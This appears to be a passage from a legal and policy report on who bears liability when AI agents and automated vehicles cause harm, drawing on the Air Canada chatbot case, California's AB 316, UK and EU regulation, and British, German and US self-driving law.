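All three could apply to the refund agent. The retailer may have chosen it without testing it, or given it dangerous access to customers' accounts. The retailer also can't delegate its duty to pay the refunds it owes. So even the comparison most favourable to deployers gives them only limited protection.

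A more basic weakness in comparing an AI agent to an independent contractor is that the agent can't be sued. A victim who can't sue a builder's client can still sue the builder, who normally has insurance. An AI agent has no money and isn't a legal person, so excusing the retailer that deployed it would leave the customer with a claim against the software company or no claim at all.

The software company itself may be a contractor, though. If the retailer pays the company to handle refunds, and the company's own staff choose the settings and watch the agent, the retailer looks like an ordinary client. If the retailer writes the instructions and sets the limits, it's hard to see the company as independent. The retailer would then have a better excuse for a level 2 agent supervised by the company's staff than for a level 5 agent it had configured itself. A rule that reduces the deployer's responsibility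 as autonomy rises would imply the opposite.

### Animals

Animals are among the most autonomous things a person can own. Under the common law, which English-speaking countries mostly share, the keeper of a tiger is liable if it mauls someone, however strong the cage was. If a dog or other domestic animal hurts someone, a keeper who wasn't careless is traditionally liable only if they knew that particular animal was dangerous. Many American states have passed stricter laws, and in California a dog's owner is liable even for its first bite.

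A tiger's keeper can't avoid liability by pleading that the tiger acted on its own, since the animal's independence is part of the reason liability is strict. But the rule doesn't get stricter as the animal gets more freedom, and the keeper is strictly liable whether the tiger is caged or on a lead. Liability depends on how dangerous the species is and, for domestic animals, on what the keeper knew.

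A retailer whose agent has already leaked one customer's details is in much the same position as the owner of a dog that has bitten somebody. It would make sense to treat a second leak more strictly than the first, whatever the agent's autonomy level. The comparison is less helpful for the developer, because a software company can change its agent's behaviour with an update, while a breeder has no influence over a dog after selling it.

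### Which comparison fits?

The retailer's AI agent seems most like an employee, because it works on the retailer's business every day, follows the retailer's policy, and the retailer can stop using it at any time. But courts are currently more likely to treat it as a tool, because the law has always treated software that way.

Calling the agent a tool can leave the victim worse off, even though it sounds tough on the deployer. A retailer that properly tested and monitored its agent may owe the customer nothing for the leak, but it would have to pay if a clerk had carelessly sent the same email.

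| Comparison | When the deployer is liable | What a higher autonomy level changes |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | When the worker does something wrong in the course of the job | Nothing, in most countries |
| Independent contractor | After careless selection, for especially dangerous work, or under a duty it cannot hand over | May relieve the deployer, if the agent counts as independent |
| Domestic animal | After carelessness, or if the keeper knew the animal was dangerous | Nothing directly |
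| Wild animal | Even if the keeper took every precaution | Nothing |
| Tool | When the person using it was careless | Switching off supervision may be evidence of carelessness |

### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known attempt to blame the software involved a much simpler system, Air Canada's chatbot. In 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly to a grandmother's funeral. According to the chatbot, Moffatt could buy a full-price ticket and claim the airline's bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy actually required passengers to ask for the discount before they flew, and it refused to pay.

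Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), Air Canada argued that Moffatt should have followed a link in the chatbot's answer, which led to the correct policy. In 2024 the tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and fees.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", but never explained why. In the passage that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces, the tribunal wrote that the airline was suggesting, "in effect", that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". Many accounts report this as the airline's own statement, though it was the tribunal's description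 of the airline's argument. The tribunal answered that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that it made no difference whether wrong information came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

An ordinary web page has no autonomy, so this rule applies whatever a system's autonomy level. The chatbot would rank high on Feng and colleagues' scale because no employee approved its answers before passengers read them, but the tribunal didn't ask about that.

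The case has limits as a precedent. A small-claims tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and the chatbot could only talk, not take actions. The claim was also for negligent misrepresentation, and the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a stronger defence, at least against this type of claim.

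### California bars the defence

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, wrote the principle into the state's Civil Code. When a plaintiff alleges harm from AI that a defendant "developed, modified, or used", the defendant may not argue in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

The defence would probably have failed even without the new law. The Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had used it successfully, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as codifying the "obvious". But the Assembly committee thought the law might matter more later, once systems do things that their owners don't want and that nobody can trace to a human design choice.

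Business groups opposed the bill. TechNet, which represents technology companies, feared that it would impose strict liability for any harm associated with AI by shutting out arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce later told the Senate committee that courts might refuse to hear any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The bill had no clause preserving other defences when it reached the committee, but the final text allows defendants to present any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, as well as evidence that another person or entity was at fault.

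That leaves the retailer several ways to contest a claim over the leaked bank details. In a negligence claim, the customer has to prove that the retailer owed a duty of care and broke it, and that this caused the harm. The retailer can reply that it was careful because it tested the agent on thousands of old messages, gave it access to bank details only when a refund was due, and checked a sample of its emails every week. It can also argue that no careful retailer would have foreseen a leak of this kind, or that the leak made no difference because the thief who emptied the account had bought the same details from somebody else a month earlier. Or it can blame a faulty update from the software company, or the customer for giving the wrong email address.

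Foreseeability complicates this defense, because claiming that an agent acted on its own is close to claiming that nobody could have predicted what it would do. According to an earlier committee analysis, cited by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, defendants might argue that their AI had acted unforeseeably, and the bill was meant to prevent this. But the final text expressly lets defendants present evidence on foreseeability, so it seems narrower than that analysis implied.

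Courts will have to draw a line between the two. A fairly sensible one would let the retailer bring evidence about what a careful retailer would have known, such as test results and other firms' experience. The retailer could not argue that the agent's independence itself made the harm unforeseeable or broke the connection between the retailer's decisions and the customer's loss.

The statute may also affect how juries divide fault. In California, a wrongdoer pays only its own share of losses such as distress, which have no market price. Without the new section, a retailer might have asked a jury to put 60% of the fault on the agent, and the customer could not have collected that share from anyone. The final text allows evidence about the fault of another "person or entity", which presumably excludes a refund agent.

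The statute defines AI as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and treats every level alike. It rules out the crudest version of the falling rule, in which an autonomous system excuses its deployer completely, but not the gradual version that Smakman and Soder proposed, because theirs depends on what reasonable care required of someone with little control.

Either side could therefore still use the level as evidence. A retailer at level 4 can point to the clerk who approved sensitive emails. A retailer at level 5 can say that it had no chance to stop this email, but the customer's lawyer will ask who switched off the approvals and why.

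AB 316 also doesn't make careful parties pay. Plaintiffs still have to prove every element of their case, as the Senate Judiciary Committee noted. If the retailer and the software company both took reasonable care, a customer who can sue only for negligence bears the loss.

The Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, seems to take a similar view of the excuse. Brinsa reports that its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has refused to treat AI agents as independent actors. Brinsa argues that responsibility will fall on whoever wrote the instructions, granted the authority and controlled the evidence. In the PocketOS case, that would mean asking how a token that could delete live data ended up in a file the agent could read. However, a chairman's opinion doesn't bind the courts, and the Commission doesn't decide private claims for compensation.

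### The UK's five levels

UK regulators have published an autonomy scale but declined to attach any reduction in responsibility to it. The scale appears in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), published by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together the regulators for competition and consumer protection, financial services, data protection and communications.

The lowest level on its scale is a "tool", which does only what a person asks at that moment. An "assistant" can plan a few steps and propose what to do next, but leaves a person to carry it out. An "operator" completes a limited task, such as submitting an expense claim, once someone authorises it. A "collaborator" starts and coordinates work without constant prompting, but needs human approval for high-impact decisions. At the top, an "autonomous actor" makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself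 with little human help. The DRCF described the top two levels as still mostly theoretical in March 2026, but that description is probably already out of date.

The DRCF cites Feng and colleagues for the idea of levels, but its scale is quite different. Feng and colleagues use "operator" and "collaborator" for the human at their two lowest levels, while the DRCF uses these words for the AI at its third and fourth. The overnight refund agent is at level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale but is probably only an operator on the DRCF's, since it does one limited job.

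The scale has no legal consequences. According to the DRCF, a system's autonomy "does not diminish organisational responsibility for legal compliance". The paper is meant to encourage discussion and carries a warning not to take it as policy. It doesn't settle *which* organisation is responsible, and it describes a "many hands problem" in which accountability is split between the companies that supply the model, build the system and deploy it.

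The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), a DRCF member that enforces consumer law, has been more definite. Under its March 2026 guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, a business is responsible for what its AI agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

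The CMA's guidance uses a refund agent as an example. The retailer should train the agent on customers' legal rights and the retailer's returns policy, and someone with suitable experience should regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers. If the agent keeps ignoring an extended returns period, for instance, the retailer should quickly correct the agent's instructions. The CMA also asks businesses to keep "a human in the loop" who actively checks that the agent's decisions are correct. Read strictly, that might rule out level 5. But in the refund example the CMA asks only for regular review, which staff could do the next morning.

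The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), research that accompanied the guidance, warns that greater autonomy makes an agent's errors more serious. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026), highlights the CMA's remark that greater autonomy "also brings greater responsibility". The CMA's central principle is that a business is responsible for how it treats consumers whether it uses people or AI, so the remark most likely means that a retailer with a more autonomous agent has to do more to meet the same standard.

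Data protection law is the main area where the degree of autonomy already changes a UK deployer's duties. In the DRCF's paper, a large retailer uses an AI assistant that starts refunds, applies discounts and offers credit. If the assistant makes a decision about a customer with no human involved, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, the retailer must apply special safeguards, including meaningful human involvement. Refusing credit could well have such an effect, but refusing a refund on a lamp probably doesn't. Passing this threshold gives the retailer more duties and doesn't move any responsibility to the developer.

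According to the DRCF's (2026) summary of its discussions with industry, firms had wanted more graduated duties that depended on what a system does, how much autonomy it has and where a business uses it, rather than simply on whether regulators label it "agentic". An agent in consumer finance might then face stricter duties than an office assistant. Firms also asked for tiers of liability and a clear "issuer of record" when one company's agent works inside another company's systems.

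The first request is compatible with what the regulators have said, because duties to test and monitor can grow with autonomy while the deployer remains fully responsible. Tiers of liability are harder to reconcile with the regulators' position. They would do no harm if they only settled who reimburses whom after the customer has been paid, but they would contradict the CMA's guidance if they limited what the customer could claim from the retailer.

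The regulators held to their position later in the year. In October 2026 the data protection regulator said that companies remain responsible for protecting personal data even when AI acts autonomously (Hodge, 2026, *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*). Its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Neely, 2026, *AI agents*). Neely, an adviser on technology governance, points out that the regulator was making enquiries and had not found anyone in breach. The regulator also admitted that the way developers train large models makes it technically difficult to comply with existing data protection law. At the end of the month, the four regulators issued a joint statement through the DRCF, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing law applies to personal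 AI agents.

Personal agents are a harder case because the people who deploy them are ordinary consumers. When Meta launched its agent Muse in the UK in November 2026, the CMA (2026) responded that suppliers must understand and act on the risks, since they will always know far more about the product than their customers. It said customers should be able to control how much autonomy the agent has, and the terms should not surprise them about who is responsible if something goes wrong. Meta changed its terms after the CMA raised concerns. The CMA also advised customers to check that the agent's permissions match the risks they are prepared to accept, which suggests some of the risk stays with them. A shopper can't test an agent on 5,000 old requests, so it seems right to expect less of a shopper than of a retailer.

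### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives deployers duties that apply before anything goes wrong, and most of them depend on what the system is for. They cover "high-risk" systems, chiefly those for listed uses such as recruitment, education, credit scoring and policing. A deployer of such a system must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. These duties were set to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses.

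A retailer that uses AI to rank job applicants would have all these duties, even if a manager read every application and made every decision. The same retailer's refund agent is not on the list, so it could run at level 5 without triggering them. Missing out on a job because of a bad ranking is usually worse than losing $400, so the difference makes sense even though the refund agent is more autonomous.

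Autonomy matters in two places in the Act. First, a system with a listed use can fall outside the high-risk category if it does only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. This exception never covers systems that profile people, such as one that ranks applicants. Second, Article 14 requires human oversight measures to be proportionate to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use, though the Act contains no scale for measuring autonomy. The provider must design these measures, and the deployer must carry out those that the provider assigns to it.

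The AI Act doesn't give victims a right to compensation. The new Product Liability Directive does, but mainly against manufacturers. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This applies directly to Matthias's lift if the lift injures somebody, but not if it only causes a delay.

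A manufacturer can still avoid liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless national law removes that defence. It can't reduce what it owes the victim by showing that a third party, such as a careless deployer, helped cause the damage.

The directive matters to the retailer only if the retailer counts as a manufacturer, which it would if it built its own agent, put its own name on someone else's, or substantially modified one outside the original maker's control. The directive also covers only death, injury, damage to property and the destruction of data, with exceptions for property and data used for work. Purely financial losses and breaches of privacy are not enough by themselves, so the directive wouldn't help the customer whose bank details went to a stranger.

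That customer has a better claim under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Article 82 lets anyone who suffers damage from a breach of the law claim compensation from the organisation that decided how and why to use the data, which here is the retailer. The retailer avoids liability only if it proves that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2024, in a case about the German legal publisher juris, that a company can't prove this just by blaming someone who was acting under its authority, so blaming its software probably wouldn't work either.

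## How have driving-automation levels been used to divide responsibility?

Lawmakers have thought about automated cars for longer than about AI agents, and have had a standard scale for the cars since 2014. Smakman and Soder modelled their graded proposal for agents on British law for automated cars. But British law doesn't grade responsibility by level, and German and American law mostly don't either. Under these laws, responsibility depends on whether a human still has to drive, which affects a private owner quite differently from a company that runs driverless taxis.

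### The six levels

SAE International, an association of engineers, defines six levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5, in the latest edition of its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). A feature's level depends on who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road, who takes over when something fails, and where the system can work.

At level 0 the driver does all the driving. A car that brakes by itself in an emergency is still at level 0, because a momentary intervention doesn't count as driving automation. At level 1 the system either steers or controls the speed, as adaptive cruise control does, and at level 2 it does both. The driver must still watch the road and deal with whatever the system misses.

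From level 3, the system does all the driving while it is switched on, including watching for hazards. At level 3, the person in the driving seat can look away, but must take over when the system alerts them to do so, and must notice an obvious fault such as broken suspension. At level 4, nobody needs to be ready to take over. If something fails, the system brings the car to a safe stop itself, for example by pulling onto the hard shoulder. A level 4 system works only in certain conditions, perhaps in one city or on motorways, whereas a level 5 system can drive wherever a typical human could.

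| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over after a failure | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2: partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3: conditional automation | System | System | Human, when asked | Limited conditions |
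| 4: high automation | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5: full automation | System | System | System | Wherever a human could drive |

A level applies to the feature in use, not to the whole car. One car might have level 1 cruise control, a level 3 feature for traffic jams and a level 4 feature that parks it. A level also describes what people are supposed to do, whether or not they do it. Someone who falls asleep while using a level 3 feature is still the person meant to take over.

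SAE International treats its driving-automation levels as names for different arrangements rather than as a ranking, and denies that level 4 is "better" than level 3. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks, for example, have run at level 4 for decades, but their job is much easier than that of a level 3 car on an open road in the rain. A higher level doesn't reliably mean a more capable or more dangerous system, which complicates any attempt to make responsibility rise or fall in proportion to the level.

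### What the scale leaves out

SAE International describes its levels as "technical rather than legal". The standard imposes no requirements, and the roles it gives to people and systems concern the operation of the vehicle. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do. SAE hopes the levels will help lawmakers define which vehicles a law covers, so a statute can reasonably apply to level 4 cars, but the statute itself has to set the legal consequences.

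The engineers also strongly advise against using "control" without careful qualification, because it has several legal meanings. Saying that a driver "does not have control" might wrongly suggest that people have lost all authority over the car. The warning also applies to the principle that liability should follow control.

SAE's definition of the driving task excludes decisions about whether, when and where to travel. SAE treats these as the user's decisions, even if software helps with them. In a driverless fleet, a "dispatcher" may make them. At levels 4 and 5, SAE also expects the user or dispatcher to check that the vehicle is ready for the road and decide whether to switch the system on. These are a deployer's decisions, and somebody has to make them at every level, so a higher level means less work for the driver but not necessarily for the deployer.

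### Why Britain wanted a clear line

The British rules grew out of a three-year review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform. *Automated Vehicles* (2022) summarises their recommendations. The commissions borrowed much of SAE's vocabulary but didn't tie any legal consequence to an SAE level. During their consultations, they had found that even people in the field disagreed about what each level covered.

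In their full report, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission accepted that driving technology forms a continuum, and that a very good assistance feature may look much like a self-driving one. But they wanted a sharp legal distinction between the two, because "humans either pay attention or they do not". Research shows that people find it harder to monitor a task passively than to do it. Once they stop paying attention to the road, they can do little about an imminent collision. The Commissions concluded that if the law lets people look away, it can't then hold them accountable for what they failed to see.

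This is a narrower form of the argument from lost control. It excuses people only if they were entitled not to watch, so it wouldn't excuse a driver who stopped watching a level 2 system because it usually worked.

### The self-driving test

Parliament adopted most of this in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if it has a feature designed to let it travel "autonomously" and can do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously when its equipment controls its motion and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The government assesses this for particular places and circumstances, so a car might pass on motorways but fail in towns.

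"Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic rules. A statement of safety principles has to spell out what counts as acceptably safe. The Act requires the government to aim for cars that are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which is a higher standard than the average driver meets.

If a vehicle passes, the government can authorise it. The authorisation must specify whether each self-driving feature needs a "user-in-charge", a person who isn't driving but sits where they could take control. A feature that can drive only on motorways might need one, whereas a driverless taxi wouldn't.

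### The user-in-charge's immunity

While the feature is on, the user-in-charge commits no offence if the car speeds, runs a red light or otherwise drives illegally. The immunity can last briefly after they take over. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission give the example of a car that turns the wrong way into a one-way street just before its user takes the wheel. The user is safe from prosecution if a careful driver could not have done better.

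The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* limits the user's immunity in several ways. The car may issue a "transition demand", a warning that the user must take control within a certain time. If the user doesn't, the immunity ends when the time runs out, unless the offence results from the car's failure to handle the missed handover safely. The immunity also doesn't cover unpaid tolls or a car the user leaves parked illegally, and users lose it if they tamper with the car so that it drives itself where it isn't authorised to.

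For other purposes, the user-in-charge still counts as the driver. They must be sober and licensed, make sure that children wear seat belts, and report accidents. In a criminal trial, they have to prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and, normally, that no transition period had run out. That would be difficult without the car's records, so the Commissions wanted every authorised car to log when its system was switched on and off.

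### Who answers for the driving?

Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer that put it forward for approval. The entity has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test. It must be reputable, competent and financially sound, so that an organisation with money remains responsible for the software as long as the car is in use.

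Under the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's scheme, the entity does not take on the driver's criminal liability. Suppose a speed camera catches a car doing 37 miles an hour in a 30 zone. The registered keeper tells the police that the car was driving itself, and the police pass the case to a regulator. The regulator finds out from the entity what went wrong and chooses a sanction, which might be a warning, a fine or, in extreme cases, the loss of authorisation. The Commissions thought this would prevent repeat mistakes better than prosecution. They reserved criminal penalties mainly for companies and managers who mislead the regulator about safety.

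A vehicle that drives with nobody in charge on board also needs a licensed operator. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the licence is meant to give the operator general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. The operator's staff respond when the car breaks down, crashes or meets something it can't handle, but they don't watch the road for it. The Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* also makes operators responsible for keeping vehicles roadworthy.

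The immunity covers offences and penalty charges, while compensation for victims, such as an injured cyclist, falls under an older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim, who doesn't have to prove that anyone was at fault. Taylor Wessing's *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act* calls this "single insurer" cover because the same policy protects the person in the driving seat and other victims. The insurer can then try to recover the money from anyone else who is liable, such as the manufacturer.

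The victim's claim therefore goes first to the owner's insurer, not to the developer. How much of the cost eventually reaches the developer will depend on insurers' later claims to recover it, and the Commissions warned that existing product liability law is hard to apply to new technology. If insurers usually fail to recover the money, owners will go on paying for accidents through their premiums.

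Under a separate rule in the 2018 Act, the insurer owes nothing to the person in charge if the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting the car start driving itself when it wasn't appropriate. Someone who switches on a motorway feature in a snowstorm might therefore lose their claim, but a cyclist hit by the car would not.

| Task | Ordinary car | Self-driving car with a user-in-charge | Self-driving car with nobody in charge on board |
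|---|---|---|---|
| Answering to the authorities for how the car drives | Driver | Authorised self-driving entity | Authorised self-driving entity |
| Dealing with problems the car can't handle | Driver | User-in-charge, after a transition demand | Licensed operator |
| Seat belts, loads and similar duties | Driver | User-in-charge | Mostly the operator, depending on its licence |
| First payment to an injured cyclist | Driver's insurer, if the driver was careless | Car's insurer, whoever was careless | Car's insurer, whoever was careless |

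### A threshold, not a scale

In Britain, a driver's responsibility for driving ends all at once when an authorised feature takes over, subject to the limits above, rather than falling gradually as the car does more. A driver at level 2, whose car steers and brakes by itself, is as responsible for speeding as a driver at level 0. Connected Automated Driving's *What could future laws for automated vehicles look like?* (2022) summarises the Commissions' position as "either/or", since a technology can't be a bit self-driving.

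The line doesn't match a boundary between SAE levels either. SAE expects a level 3 user to notice an obvious mechanical failure without a warning. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission thought this was too much to expect of people who had been told they needn't pay attention, since even fully alert drivers often cope badly with a burst tyre. They wanted a feature to count as self-driving only if it is safe enough even when the user responds to nothing except a transition demand. Some level 3 features might meet that standard and others might not, and a level 4 feature would fail if the government thought it drove badly.

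There is arguably a second threshold, where the car no longer needs a user-in-charge. A licensed operator, who may well be the deployer, then takes over most of the remaining duties. Even with two thresholds, responsibility still changes in steps rather than gradually.

The Act therefore supports only part of Smakman and Soder's proposal. It is a good precedent for not holding people responsible for driving they were entitled to ignore, but not for reducing someone's share of responsibility a little at each level or reducing what victims can claim from the deployer's side. The immunity is also available only to "an individual" who is in the vehicle, so a company can't be a user-in-charge. Applied to the retailer's refund agent, the same rule would protect the clerk, not the retailer.

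A sharp line has its own drawbacks. A manufacturer with an excellent level 2 system could choose never to apply for authorisation, leaving its customers responsible for everything the car did. Customers might also come to trust the system as if it were self-driving. To address this, the Commissions proposed making it a crime to market an unauthorised feature as self-driving. *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, reports that the government laid regulations on such marketing terms in July 2026. This should reduce the confusion, but it doesn't help drivers who know the rules and still stop paying attention.

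### Progress since 2024

Most of this is still untested in practice. The authorisation scheme was not yet in force in June 2026, and the government can't authorise any vehicle until the statement of safety principles takes effect. In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, Lightwood (2026) told Parliament that month that a draft was open for consultation and that the final statement would go to Parliament in 2027. The consultation closed in September. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), the law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027.

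The 2018 Act's insurance rules apply only to vehicles that the government has listed as automated, and as of June 2026 it hadn't listed any (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, 2026). So there is still no evidence about whether the British design prevents accidents or gets victims paid.

### Germany's keeper

German law starts with the vehicle's keeper (*Halter*), roughly whoever uses the vehicle for their own purposes, pays for it and decides when it runs. This is usually the owner, but can be someone who leases the vehicle. Under the Road Traffic Act, the keeper is strictly liable if the vehicle's operation injures someone or damages property, no matter who was driving or how carefully. There are few exceptions apart from force majeure. This rule is much older than driving automation, and is probably the closest traffic law comes to a rule for deployers.

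The driver is also liable unless they prove they weren't at fault. Two amendments have changed the driver's position a great deal, and the keeper's less.

The first, in 2017, allowed "highly" and "fully" automated driving, roughly SAE level 3 and some of level 4. The person who switches the system on is still legally the driver, even when not steering. They may turn away from the traffic, but must take over without delay if the system prompts them to, or if they should recognize from "obvious circumstances" that it can no longer handle the situation. The British Commissions rejected the second of these duties as too demanding. Still, a German driver who used the system properly has a good chance of proving they weren't at fault.

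The same amendment doubled the limit on strict liability when an automated system causes the harm. For deaths and injuries, the limit rose from €5 million to €10 million per accident. Suppose an automated bus causes €8 million of injuries. The victims can claim the full amount from the keeper without proving fault. With an ordinary bus, they could claim only €5 million this way and would have to show that somebody was careless to get the rest. The higher limit makes sense because an automated bus may have no careless driver for the victims to sue for the remaining €3 million.

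The second amendment, in 2021, allowed vehicles with no driver in approved areas, which corresponds to level 4. The keeper must maintain the vehicle's safety systems and make sure that it has a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch it off remotely and approve manoeuvres that it suggests. The supervisor doesn't have to watch it constantly. Vehicles that can't go faster than 20 kilometres an hour are normally exempt from strict liability, but the amendment removed this exemption for slow shuttles while they are driving themselves.

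German law therefore affects the driver and the keeper differently as automation increases. The driver becomes easier to excuse, until there is no driver. The keeper is strictly liable at every level, but the limit on damages is higher once automation is involved, and the keeper takes on more duties when there is no driver. This increase is modest, but it comes closer than anything in British law to making responsibility rise with automation. Applying the rule also takes very little measurement, because a court has to establish only whether the automated system was driving.

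### When the software is the driver

U.S. states decide who counts as a driver and when accident victims can sue. Several do not require anyone in the car to be the driver. Florida law treats the automated driving system as the operator while it is engaged, whether or not a person is in the vehicle.

Florida's rule mainly stops old traffic laws, which assume that every car has a human driver, from making driverless cars illegal or treating a passenger as the driver. It doesn't make the software responsible as a human driver would be, because software can't pay a fine or go to prison. It also does little to settle who pays an injured pedestrian.

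Other states have named a person or company. A 2017 Texas law made the owner of the automated driving system the operator, but only for deciding whether the vehicle had complied with traffic laws. Georgia's definition of an operator includes whoever causes a fully autonomous vehicle to travel with its system engaged, which describes a deployer quite well. In California, police once had nobody to ticket when a driverless car made an illegal turn. Since July 2026, they have been able to send a notice of noncompliance to the company behind the car.

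Under the Texas wording, much can depend on who owns the system. A robotaxi company that builds its own software clearly does. But someone who buys a car may own its computer and only license the software, and it isn't obvious whether that makes them the system's "owner". A retailer that pays a monthly subscription for an AI agent to handle refunds would face the same question.

A few states have gone beyond traffic law and made rules about civil liability. A 2016 Michigan law requires a manufacturer that runs its own on-demand automated fleet under the state's special scheme to assume liability for every incident in which the automated system is at fault. In Tennessee, the system counts as the driver when a court decides whether a private owner is liable for an injury, provided the system was fully engaged and the owner used it reasonably and followed the manufacturer's instructions. Tennessee's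 rule comes closest to a precedent for relieving a deployer of responsibility. Elsewhere, victims mostly rely on ordinary negligence and product liability law.

### The commuter and the taxi company

These laws affect deployers so differently partly because "deployer" covers both someone who owns one car and a company that runs a thousand. Suppose a commuter replaces an ordinary car with one that drives itself on the motorway. In Britain, the authorised entity would answer for the motorway driving. The commuter would still own the car but would have less responsibility, because another party had taken over part of the work.

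Suppose a taxi company replaces its drivers with automated cars. Before the change, the company owned, dispatched and maintained the cars, while each driver was personally responsible for speeding and for watching the road. Because many taxi drivers are self-employed, the company could often argue that it wasn't liable for their mistakes. Once the drivers are gone, the company takes over their duties other than driving, such as noticing a flat tyre or helping passengers after a crash. If it also built the driving system, as Waymo did for its robotaxis, it is responsible for the driving too.

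The same technology at the same level can therefore reduce one deployer's responsibility and increase another's, depending on who did the driver's job before and who does it now.

When the fleet operator and the developer are separate companies, British law offers a sensible way to divide responsibility between them. The developer is responsible if the cars keep misreading a road sign. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission expect the operator to have enough staff for the busiest times, because many cars may need help at once. Their examples from 2021 include flash floods, queues at petrol stations and protests on motorways. If a flood strands 100 cars and only two people are on duty to help, the operator has plainly failed, even though the software may have done nothing wrong.

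A retailer that runs its refund agent at level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale is much more like the taxi company than the commuter. It uses the agent commercially, on thousands of other people's cases, and it has removed the clerk who used to handle the unusual ones. A courier's new wording could confuse the agent about 500 parcels in one night, just as a flood could strand 100 cars. Like the licensed operator, the retailer would need enough people to notice such failures and respond to them, even though it didn't write the software. Someone whose personal agent does the household shopping is closer to the commuter.

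Even the commuter's immunity depends on arrangements that most AI agents lack. One is official approval, as Smakman and Soder noted. The commuter also relies on a solvent company that has accepted responsibility for the car's driving, and on an insurer that will pay victims without disputing fault. If a legislature copied the immunity without these arrangements, customers could lose their claim against the retailer and get nothing in its place.

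## What happens when a person must answer for a partly automated car?

Most of these laws depend on whether a human still has to drive. That question is hardest at levels 2 and 3, where the software steers and controls the speed but a person must watch the road or be ready to take over. If people can't do this reliably, holding them responsible for the car's mistakes may be unfair and may not prevent many crashes.

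### Watching a car that rarely fails

In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, explains that supervising a car gets harder as its automation gets better. Researchers have known since about 1950 that even trained operators struggle to pay attention to dull tasks. Drivers will be ready to brake at every stop sign if their car stops at only half of them, but hardly anyone will be ready if it has stopped at 999 in a row and then drives through the next. A fatal crash can develop within seconds, while a driver whose attention has drifted may need tens of seconds to understand what is happening.

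The car in this example stays at level 2 from the first stop sign to the thousandth, and the driver's duty doesn't change, but the driver becomes much less able to fulfil it.

Crash reports offer weak support for this. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* covers crashes from January 2015 to August 2025. News reports mentioned distraction in 28.7% of the crashes that involved cars with low-level automation, compared with 9.8% for other vehicles. But speeding was also more common (24.0% against 13.1%), which inattention doesn't explain. People who buy such cars may drive differently, and journalists may be more likely to mention distraction when a car has an assistance system.

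### How long people take to take over

At level 3, the car warns the driver when they need to take over. The best recent summary of how people respond is *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles. It measures takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate action, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way.

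In one analysis of 520 takeovers from earlier research, drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take control, but the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In another analysis, of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, the average was about 1.14 seconds. The manufacturers' drivers were probably trained test drivers who were watching the road, so ordinary drivers are likely to be slower.

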